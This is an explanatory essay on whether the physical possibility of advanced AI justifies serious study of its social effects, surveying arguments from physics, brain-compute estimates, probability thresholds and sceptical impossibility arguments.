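# Does the physical possibility of advanced AI justify serious analysis of its effects on society?

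## The argument, and what "possible" can mean

Advanced AI is software that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. If it is far better than any human, it is usually called superintelligence. Long before anyone had built anything close to advanced AI, scientists and philosophers disagreed over whether its effects on society deserved serious study. Some argued that they did, because brains are made of ordinary matter and no known law of nature prevents other matter from doing the same work better. Critics answered that countless physically possible things will never happen, and that scholars have enough to do studying existing machines.

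Ethicists had the same dispute in the 2000s over molecular manufacturing and drugs to halt ageing, and anyone who must decide whether to fund research on a technology that does not exist yet will face it again.

### The argument as its defenders gave it

The best-known statement of the physics point is *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), published in The Independent on 1 May 2014. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that no physical law precludes "particles from being organised in ways that perform even more advanced computations" than the particles in human brains do.

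The philosopher Nick Bostrom had based his argument on ignorance about the future instead of on physics. To assume that AI is impossible or thousands of years away, Bostrom (2006) wrote in *Welcome to a world of exponential change*, "seems at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption". On this view, anyone who describes the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making a large assumption that may turn out false, and should also consider the alternative. Bostrom had used nearly the same words in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000). Another philosopher, Alfred Nordmann, replied sharply to them in *If and Then* (2007), objecting that Bostrom had reversed the burden of proof.

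Put together and stripped of everything else, the two passages give this argument:

1. No law of nature rules out machines more intelligent than people.
2. If no law of nature rules something out, nobody can be certain that it will never happen.
3. If such machines came, their effects on society would be enormous.
4. If nobody can be certain that something will never happen, and its effects would be enormous, then those effects deserve serious study.
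5. So the effects of machines more intelligent than people deserve serious study.

The argument depends most on premise 4, the only premise that contains a judgment about what people ought to look into. The others describe the world. Premise 4's standard is also very easy to meet. Nordmann counts time travel among the things that physics allows, and time travel would also have enormous effects on society, yet few people would fund research into those effects. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for reasoning that goes from the bare fact that something could happen to a conclusion about what to do.

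None of the defenders, however, relied on premise 4 in this bare form. Hawking and colleagues open with the pace of research. They list self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! and the phone assistants of the day, and attribute these to unprecedented investment and a maturing theory. They then describe the stakes, from ending war, disease and poverty to losing control of the machines. Finally, they complain that little serious research was under way outside a few non-profit institutes, four of which they name. They include the sentence about particles to answer one objection, that advanced AI cannot be built at all. Their request was also modest. The University of Cambridge (2014) announced the article as a call for more research on possible risks.

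One passage in it goes beyond what the rest had shown. The question there is whether humanity would shrug if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity clearly would not, but those aliens have announced their arrival, whereas nobody had announced the arrival of superintelligence.

Bostrom stated his premises more explicitly. When five commentators criticised his article in the journal Futures, he numbered his claims in a reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003): people should assign substantial probability to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years; the event would have immense ramifications; therefore the scenario deserves serious attention. "Substantial probability" is a far stronger premise than "nobody can be certain", and he tried to support it with estimates of the brain's processing power and two proposed routes to the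 software. Among the commentators, Ellen Jenkins accepted that the scenario deserved attention but denied that it was probable. Steve Fuller granted the probability but doubted that the consequences would be so large unless ordinary people across the world got hold of the machines. Jenkins's position is more relevant here because it shows that a person can think advanced AI unlikely and still want somebody to study it.

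Recent versions of the argument rely even less on physics. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that developers can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across the board, and concludes that progress would be unlikely to stop exactly there. The paper states this conclusion with low confidence, and considers it more likely that progress either levels off earlier or continues fairly smoothly into weak artificial superintelligence (ASI). It still tells AI researchers that they have a responsibility to take the idea seriously.

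### Kinds of possibility

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "possible", which people use for at least five different things. Futurists are no more careful than anyone else: van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, found that they often treat "possible", "plausible" and "probable" as interchangeable. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, arranges the terms as a ladder on which each rung is harder to reach than the one below. Slightly shortened, and with an asteroid added near the top, it looks like this:

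| Term | What qualifies | An example that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | Anything that involves no contradiction | A perpetual motion machine |
| Physically possible | Anything the laws of nature do not rule out | A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan |
| Technically possible | Anything people could in fact build, given a route, resources and time | A city bus service with horses, today |
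| Plausible | Anything that would not greatly surprise people who know the world as it is | An impact by an asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth |
| Probable | Anything with a high enough probability to expect it | |

Physical possibility is a weak property. Philosophers usually define it as consistency with the laws of nature, as Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner do in their encyclopedia entry. Even an empty universe is physically possible on that definition, as Gyenis (2025) points out in *Physical empirical and conditional inductive possibility*. The philosopher of science John Norton argues for a stricter definition in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, under which the possible is what our evidence positively allows. The empty universe fails his test, because evidence consists of facts about a world with things in it. Under Norton's definition, the sentence about particles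 would not be enough by itself to show that advanced AI is possible. That would require evidence in favor of such machines, and the absence of a physical law against them would not count.

Most of the difficulty is in the step from physical to technical possibility. Nordmann complains that promoters of nanotechnology skip this step and assume that engineers can make whatever is physically possible. "Cannot build" can mean either that we cannot build something yet or that we never will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the example of travel from London to New York in under an hour, which nobody can do because planes that fast do not exist yet. Engineers will never build the mountain of gold, however, because this planet does not have enough gold. In 2014 nobody knew which of these two cases superhuman AI resembled, and nobody could work it out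 from the laws of physics alone.

The distinction also helps in assessing claims that advanced AI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the thesis that artificial general intelligence is impossible because its builders would need to model systems of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model. Somebody could accept this claim about the limits of modelling and also accept the 2014 sentence, because an arrangement of particles that outperforms a brain need not be a computer running a program, and might instead be a better brain. Extending the 2014 claim to software requires the further argument that brains are physical systems, that computers can reproduce what physical systems do, and that a computer can therefore in principle do whatever a brain does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* identifies this argument as the main theoretical objection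 to its thesis.

Epistemic possibility is another meaning, and it does not fit on the ladder. Something is epistemically possible for a person if that person's evidence, together with flawless reasoning, does not exclude it. A detective who says that Fred cannot be the killer means that the evidence clears him, and she may have to take it back if new evidence appears. Unlike the laws of nature, epistemic possibility differs from one person to the next and changes as evidence comes in. Hawking and colleagues wrote about physical possibility, while Bostrom meant the epistemic kind when he said that no one was entitled to assume AI impossible. Premise 2 of the argument connects the two, and it holds only if "certain" means absolutely certain, because people know for every practical purpose that nobody will pile up the mountain of gold.

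Plausibility has its own weakness, because it depends on who is judging. Nordmann's test is whether people would be terribly surprised if the thing came about. But he also puts reality at the top of his ladder and remarks that it includes much that once appeared implausible. A research funder who supports only plausible topics will therefore miss the surprises, and a technology that changes a whole society is quite likely to be one of them.

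### Study, programme, policy

"Deserves serious study" can mean a philosopher writing a paper or a government spending a tenth of its science budget, so it helps to separate three levels of response. Study, meaning a paper or the work of a small group, takes the fewest resources. A programme takes more because it needs sustained funding. Policy, meaning rules or restrictions, imposes the greatest burden, partly because it falls on people who never agreed to it. A mistaken paper wastes a year of its author's time, but a mistaken ban deprives people of whatever benefits the technology would have brought, and legislators are slow to repeal bans.

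In 2017, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a body of space agencies, agreed on when to react to an asteroid that might hit Earth. Its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* calls for astronomers to issue a warning once the probability of impact passes 1%, if the object is larger than 10 metres. Space agencies begin planning possible missions at the same probability if the object is larger than 50 metres and the impact is within fifty years. Preparations on the ground begin only when the probability passes 10%, for objects larger than 20 metres and impacts within twenty years. SMPAG calls the 1% threshold a compromise between being overly alarmist and warning too late. Mission planning has a lower threshold than ground preparations because missions need decades of lead time, so even an expensive response can require planning to start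 early.

The rules were tested in early 2025. On 27 January, astronomers calculated that asteroid 2024 YR4, probably 40 to 90 metres across, had a 1.2% chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. By 18 February the figure had risen to 3.1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had already sent its first formal notification, and the minutes of IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* record a decision to notify again if the probability rose above 10%, the threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1%. At 3.1%, the evidence justified more telescope time but not emergency planning in the cities under the possible impact zone. On 24 February, after further observations, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004%, or one in 26,000. The asteroid was on the same path as before, but astronomers now knew that path better.

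Three centres separately calculated the asteroid's impact probability from orbital mechanics and a few weeks of measurements. Nobody in 2006 or 2014 could calculate the probability of superintelligence that way, so nobody could have said whether it had crossed a 1% threshold. The idea of setting different thresholds for different responses still applies to AI.

### What a probability adds

The usual tool for comparing responses is expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose that a new technology has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. A study for $200,000 would show people how to avoid a tenth of the damage, and a ban that costs the economy $1 billion would avoid all of it. The expected gains, after costs, are:

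Study: 0.001 × $1 billion − $200,000 = +$800,000
Ban: 0.001 × $10 billion − $1 billion = −$990 million

The study is worth doing if the probability is above one in 5,000, but the ban is worth imposing only if it is above one in ten. Evidence that puts the probability between those figures justifies the study but not the ban.

The example also shows that the bare argument provides no probability to put in the first column. Physical possibility is compatible with a chance of one in ten and equally with one in a trillion, and at one in a trillion the study's expected benefit is a tenth of a cent. On paper, a large enough harm can make up for a tiny probability, but Nordmann rejects that reasoning. His example is the suggestion that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. However vast the harm, he says, the proposition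 "remains simply implausible" and has not proven worthy of sustained discussion. That goes a little too far. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had asked physicists to examine the scenario before it switched the machine on, and a small study was a sensible response to a remote danger.

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) give two reasons to study the safety of artificial general intelligence before it exists, and before researchers know whether it ever will.

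One is pragmatic. If such a system arrived and nobody knew how to control it, the result could be a catastrophe, and people customarily take precautions even against catastrophes with only a slight chance of occurring. A city may put up earthquake-safe buildings although an earthquake is fairly unlikely. Everitt and colleagues then add the premise that the physics argument lacks: AGI, they write, has "more than a small probability of occurring". Without it the comparison would not work, because cities do not reinforce buildings against earthquakes that are merely consistent with the laws of geology. (Reinforced buildings are also a good deal more expensive than a study, so if the comparison holds it supports more than the authors ask of it.)

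Everitt and colleagues rely largely on surveys of experts to estimate the probability of advanced AI. A poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI gave a median date of 2045 for superhuman systems. A larger survey, sent to 550 people, produced medians between 2040 and 2050 for human-level AI, depending on the group. A third survey received 352 replies from researchers at two leading machine learning conferences, with a median of 2061 for when AI does every task better than human workers. Individual answers ranged from a few years to never. These surveys are much weaker evidence than an earthquake record, and Everitt and colleagues concede that there is little consensus. The surveys still make a probability as low as one in a trillion implausible, which is enough to justify a study on the scale of their review.

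Their other, scientific reason is that possible future AGIs are theoretically interesting, and so is the puzzle of how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. This reason doesn't require AGI to be probable, or even physically possible. Much of the work they review concerns AIXI, a mathematical description of the most intelligent agent under one formal definition. No computer could ever run AIXI in full because it would take infinite computation, but theorists still learn from it, much as engineers learn from frictionless planes. Theoretical interest justifies only a modest amount of theoretical research, however. A ministry that wants to know what advanced AI would do to employment or to war has to ask whether anyone could build it.

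## Showing that physics allows machine intelligence

The human brain is the best evidence that matter can be intelligent. It weighs about 1.5 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and contains roughly 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. The brain is an existence proof, an actual example showing that a kind of thing can exist, even if nobody understands how it works.

Nobody built the brain, though, so its existence alone does not show that software could do the same things. The further argument is that brains are physical systems and a computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as the purpose requires, so some program would make a computer behave as a brain does. This shows only that such a program exists, just as a game can have a winning strategy that no player has found yet. Most neuroscientists take the claim about the brain for granted. The claim about simulation,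 known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, is bolder.

### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single programmable machine and argued that it could compute anything people would naturally regard as computable. This left open whether a procedure can reproduce the behavior of everything in nature. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) extended the claim to nature. His principle is that a single universal computer, working "by finite means", could perfectly simulate any physical system that is "finitely realizable".

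The finitely realizable systems include every object that anyone could experiment on. A computer perfectly simulates a system if, with the right program, no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two apart. When both are prepared and measured in matching ways, their results follow the same probabilities. A machine operates by finite means if each of its steps takes at least some minimum time, involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that can be written down in full. Such a machine is an idealisation because its memory never runs out.

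Turing's machine fails this standard in classical physics. Classical quantities such as position vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than a digital machine has possible inputs. The machine can therefore only approximate the system. Deutsch responded by describing a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists then knew, it could perfectly simulate any real finite system.

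The principle is a conjecture, which Deutsch compares to the conservation of energy. He argues that no single experiment could refute it, because nobody can try every program, but that a well-tested theory contradicting it would. In *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, Nielsen (2015) gave a version that is easier to satisfy in that it requires simulation only to an arbitrary degree of approximation, but it also requires the simulation to be efficient. It allows the use of a quantum computer. Nobody had derived even this version from the laws of physics, partly because nobody knows all of the laws. Nielsen's examples of the gaps are quantum gravity, which probably matters when black holes evaporate, and the singularities of general relativity.

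Those gaps concern conditions very different from those in a brain, which is warm tissue that works through chemistry and electricity. Someone could therefore doubt the principle for black holes and still accept it for neurons. Simulating a brain also requires only modest accuracy. Neurons are noisy, so even the same brain would not respond identically if it could be run twice from the same starting point, and a simulation that behaves like a typical brain need not predict what a particular person will say next.

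Efficiency is a more serious concern, because a computer that took a billion years to simulate one second of thought would satisfy Deutsch's original principle but have no effect on society.

### Chalmers's two arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the case more formally in *The Singularity* (2010). He defines AI as artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and gives two arguments that it will exist "before long", meaning within centuries. Both conclusions hold only "absent defeaters", which are things that stop people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research.

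The emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be one. Someone who denies that the brain is a machine would need something like a strong form of Cartesian dualism, in which a nonphysical mind affects the brain in ways that nobody could reproduce. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this kind, although he does not think the matter is entirely settled.

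The premise about our capacity to emulate the brain is the weakest. Chalmers supports it partly with the simulation principle, that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and partly with the general progress of science, in which he sees no sign of a limit. The simulation principle supports only the possibility of emulation, not a date for it. General scientific progress is weak evidence for a date, even one as loose as "within centuries". But physical possibility doesn't depend on the date. If the brain is a machine and some computer could emulate it, then a machine with human-level behaviour is physically possible, even if nobody ever builds one.

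The premise that emulating a brain would yield AI is true almost by definition. Chalmers defines emulation as copying the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, and he measures intelligence by behaviour.

His evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
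3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The argument is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed either enormous luck or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. Chalmers answers by writing "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must deny that evolution produced intelligence in that way. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Human existence is poor evidence against the luck hypothesis, because however rarely intelligence evolves, anyone who can ask how likely it was lives on a planet where it evolved.

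If intelligence evolved through a one-in-a-trillion accident, repeating evolution would be a hopeless way to make it, but people could still study and copy the brains that resulted. The emulation argument is therefore the better argument that machine intelligence is physically possible. The evolutionary argument is more relevant to how hard it would be to build.

Several well-known objections to AI do not undermine either argument. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require the artificial system to be a computer in the ordinary sense, so engineers could in principle build a system that uses the same quantum processes.

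### Behaviour without consciousness

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that even a faithful emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument here does not depend on that dispute, because he stipulates that intelligence means the physical outputs that a system produces and is disposed to produce. He points out that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

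Judging a program by its outputs is the right standard for most questions about society. If a program drafts contracts as well as a lawyer does, it competes with lawyers for work even if it experiences nothing. The standard doesn't address whether the program could suffer or have rights. Evidence about its outputs can't settle those questions without a theory of consciousness.

The case also does not depend on there being one thing called intelligence. Critics say that people have many separate abilities and that no single scale ranks them. Chalmers shows that an argument about machines can use specific capacities instead, such as programming or a particular kind of reasoning. Human brains have each of these capacities, so it is physically possible for a system to have them.

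### How much computing a brain's work takes

The simulation principle gives no figure for the computing power required. The most thorough attempt to estimate it is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One such operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for scientific work.

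He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He allows one operation per signal at the low end and 100 at the high end, to cover complications such as learning, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Simple models of when 100 billion neurons fire require about the same amount of computation.

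The functional method starts from a task that software already does. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ operations per image, and people recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that human-level classification would take 100 times more compute, and that the task uses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these inputs made up, and the result's agreement with the mechanistic range only weakly supports that range.

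His two other methods use the energy that computation requires, discussed below, and the rate at which the brain moves information, which he did not check in detail. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that doing so takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The fastest computer in the public rankings is LineShine, in Shenzhen, China. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard test while drawing about 42.2 megawatts. It was still first in November, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

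| If matching one brain takes | LineShine has enough operations for |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (low end of the mechanistic range) | 220,000 brains |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (more likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith) | 2,200 brains |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (high end of the mechanistic range) | 22 brains |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (more than this is unlikely to be necessary, according to Carlsmith) | 1/450 of a brain |

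By Carlsmith's central estimate, the hardware is ample, and it already was in 2020, when a $10,000 graphics chip could do 10¹⁴ operations per second and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10¹⁷. But the estimate has substantial caveats. It leaves out memory and connection speed, and operations are useless without enough of both. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it. Most importantly, the estimate assumes the right software, "which may be very hard to create". Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts he consulted may lean towards low figures.

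The estimates could be too low or too high. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a signal arrives, it would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. One detailed model of a single neuron, scaled up to the whole brain, implies 10²¹. But the mechanistic method can also overestimate. Carlsmith tried it on a graphics chip as if he did not know how the chip worked. Counting one operation per transistor per clock tick gave 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ the chip actually performs.

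The argument from physics also does not establish these numbers. The simulation principle most directly supports simulating the brain's matter, molecule by molecule if necessary. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that following the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. LineShine would then need about 10¹⁷ years to simulate one second of brain activity, roughly ten million times the age of the universe. The lower estimates all assume that most molecular detail makes no difference to what a person can do. Many computational neuroscientists think so, and they may well be right, but that is a judgment about biology that no law of physics implies.

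### The Landauer limit

Physics does set a price on one part of computing, the erasing of information. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1; afterwards it is always 0. The machine now has fewer possible states, and since total entropy cannot fall, its surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as it lost, in the form of heat. Rolf Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy as *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At the brain's 310 kelvin, on a budget of 20 watts (20 joules a second):

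Energy per erased bit: 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Most erasures per second: 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

If the brain worked by ordinary floating-point operations, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit would cap its computation. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and leaves one erases at least 8 bits, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 9 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Current circuits erase about 512 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, and at that rate the cap would be about 10¹⁹ operations a second.

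But the brain may not work that way. Carlsmith compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs from the mortar in an old one. If the old bridge turns out to be steel, its mortar is a poor guide to how many bricks would do the same job. Some computations don't need to erase any information. When a computer splits a number into its two prime factors, the factors determine the number and vice versa, so no information has to be lost, yet the work may take a vast number of operations. Most of the experts Carlsmith consulted on this still thought that matching the brain takes fewer operations than the brain's maximum of 7 × 10²¹ erasures, but their better arguments concerned the brain's hardware and did not rely very directly on Landauer's principle.

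The limit is more informative about machines. LineShine uses about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, more than six billion times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. Its numbers are 64 bits long, and multiplying two of them erases about 33,000 bits, by the formula behind the figure of 512. The machine therefore uses some 200,000 times the minimum energy for a circuit of that kind. At Carlsmith's central estimate, LineShine would need 19 kilowatts to match one brain's computation, about a thousand times what the brain uses. Physics does not require machines to keep using that much power.

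### Beyond the human level

The brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible, but not directly that anything higher is. Hawking and colleagues made the stronger claim that computations more advanced than the brain's are possible. Inferring this from the brain requires reasons to think that human ability is not close to the upper limit.

Chalmers considers whether people might be as intelligent as any system can be, or whether better minds might be possible but hard to reach from minds like ours. He finds neither idea very plausible, and it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had already reached the limit of all possible minds. However, emulation alone does not get past the human level, because making a copy of a brain more accurate only brings it closer to the original.

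The advantage of an emulation would be speed. A program that ran 100 times as fast as a person would do a century of thinking in a year. This is less than it sounds, because some work, such as a clinical trial, depends on processes that faster thinking doesn't speed up, and because speed cannot supply a missing ability. A mouse's brain running a thousand times faster would still not learn algebra. Chalmers therefore treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities. Even so, a researcher who needs only an afternoon to do what takes colleagues a year would matter a great deal to society.

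Copying may matter more. Each new surgeon takes decades to train, but once a program has learned something, its owner can run as many trained copies as the available computers can support. By the table above, if the software existed, LineShine could supply enough operations for the thinking of 2,200 people at Carlsmith's central estimate.

Machines can also be larger than brains and use more power. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on what its owner eats, whereas LineShine draws as much power as two million brains. Physics allows far more computation than LineShine performs. Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, though its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody will build such a computer, but the calculation shows that if machine intelligence has a ceiling near the human level,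 basic limits on computing speed are not the cause.

These reasons are separate from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. An explosion requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If this continued forever, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began. Machines might still greatly outdo people through speed, numbers and size, even if self-improvement stalled like this.

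Human skill is not the upper limit of what is possible, at least for some single abilities. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself, and became stronger than any human player. A person who played ten games a day for seventy years would play about 256,000 games, so the program had nearly twenty lifetimes of practice.

### When a working machine replaces the argument

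In 2010 Chalmers believed the main obstacle to AI was software, and no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. On the evidence available then, anyone who wanted to show that a machine could do difficult mathematics had to argue from the fact that the brain, a physical system, can do it.

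Ten years later, in a 2020 report, Carlsmith used three tasks to illustrate what matching the brain would involve: solving a complex software problem within an hour from a description in English, reviewing a paper submitted to the journal Nature as well as an average reviewer would, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. At the time, people could do such tasks, but machines mostly could not.

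In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's time limit, working from the same text as the human contestants. The contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score. That September, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved eleven. AI systems have since moved on to research mathematics.

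A machine has solved olympiad problems, so we no longer need the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle or a count of synapses to establish that one can. This evidence is also better because it establishes technical possibility as well as physical possibility. The systems that solved the problems were built with machine learning, in which software improves by training on examples and practice. Chalmers had listed machine learning as one possible route and thought it would be easy to extend, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Success by this route is therefore some evidence for the stronger claim that machines can exceed people, which success by brain emulation would not have been.

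However, a working example proves only what the machine actually did. Carlsmith describes a 2018 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues in which people and image classifiers identified objects shown for a fifth of a second. The classifiers were more accurate on ordinary images by over five percentage points, but people generally did better when the experimenters altered the images. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the software had human-level vision. Similarly, a contest has clear questions, a time limit of a few hours and answers that judges can mark, so a gold medal is weaker evidence about work that has none of these. Until a machine does that kind of work, the human brain remains the proof that a physical system can do it.

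## Testing the arguments that it cannot be done

If someone proved that no machine could ever match people, studying the effects of such machines would be pointless. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report that many sceptics declare some advance impossible and conclude that nobody needs to prepare for it. They reply that a generation ago people would have called much of today's AI impossible too. That is a reason to be suspicious of such claims, but it doesn't refute them, since some things people call impossible, such as perpetual motion machines, are impossible. An analyst therefore has to work out what each argument would rule out if it were sound.

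Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the arguments by the kind of limit they claim. His subject is language models, the systems behind chatbots, so he uses producing language as well as a person does as the test of human-level ability. A sceptic may claim that this is:

1. Not computable: no program of any kind can do it.
2. Intractable: some program could do it, but it would take an impossibly long time.
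3. Unlearnable: a fast program exists, but a language model could not learn it from any feasible amount of data.
4. Beyond the model: nothing with a language model's design could represent such a program, however long its training.
5. Not a computational matter: producing language is a different kind of thing from computing, so the question of which program does it makes no sense.

Claims about computability and tractability apply to every ordinary computer, while claims about learning or design apply only to a particular way of building AI. Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments are about learning, even when they sound broader. He also distinguishes "is impossible", which needs a proof, from "may be impossible", which is a conjecture.

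### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and Roger Penrose in 1989 and 1994, argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) still lists their argument among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could derive theorems one after another. The argument goes like this:

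1. Suppose that a mathematician's mind works like a computer program. Then some formal system, F, yields exactly the theorems that the mathematician can prove.
2. Gödel showed how to write down a statement, G, which amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then G is true and F cannot prove it.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
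4. So the mathematician can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The standard reply is that the mathematician doesn't know that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. But F cannot prove that it is consistent, so the mathematician has an advantage over the machine only if she knows that it is. For a short list of textbook axioms, she may have good reasons to believe this. But F is supposed to capture everything her own brain could ever prove, and might be as complicated as the brain. Nobody could read through such a system and see that it is free of contradictions. It may well contain one, because mathematicians make mistakes. Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

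Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so F should include only what they would accept after careful reflection. This makes F more likely to be consistent, but it does not explain how anyone could know that F is consistent.

Even if the argument worked, we would learn little about society from it. A machine that could not prove one peculiar statement about itself could still design drugs or draft contracts. Guerzhoy classes the argument as a claim about computability and notes that Penrose thinks human cognition may be a different kind of computational process that no standard computer can carry out. Penrose's conclusion would therefore apply to ordinary computers but not to a machine that used the same physics as the brain, as Chalmers argued in reply.

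Other limits from logic apply to both people and machines. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that finding proofs is inherently hard, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists. But human mathematicians can't do that either, and they still find many proofs, as AI systems now do too, including new ones.

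### A proof about learning from data

Arguments about tractability use the terms P and NP. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but most computer scientists believe they are, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

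A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, though a fast method may still solve the cases that people care about. Training neural networks is an example. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of just three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that this result concerns the worst case and does not imply that every training problem met in practice is hard. Engineers routinely train networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

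Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present an impossibility proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that cognition is a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour could exist, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They deny that anybody could find such a program by machine learning, which is a claim about technical possibility.

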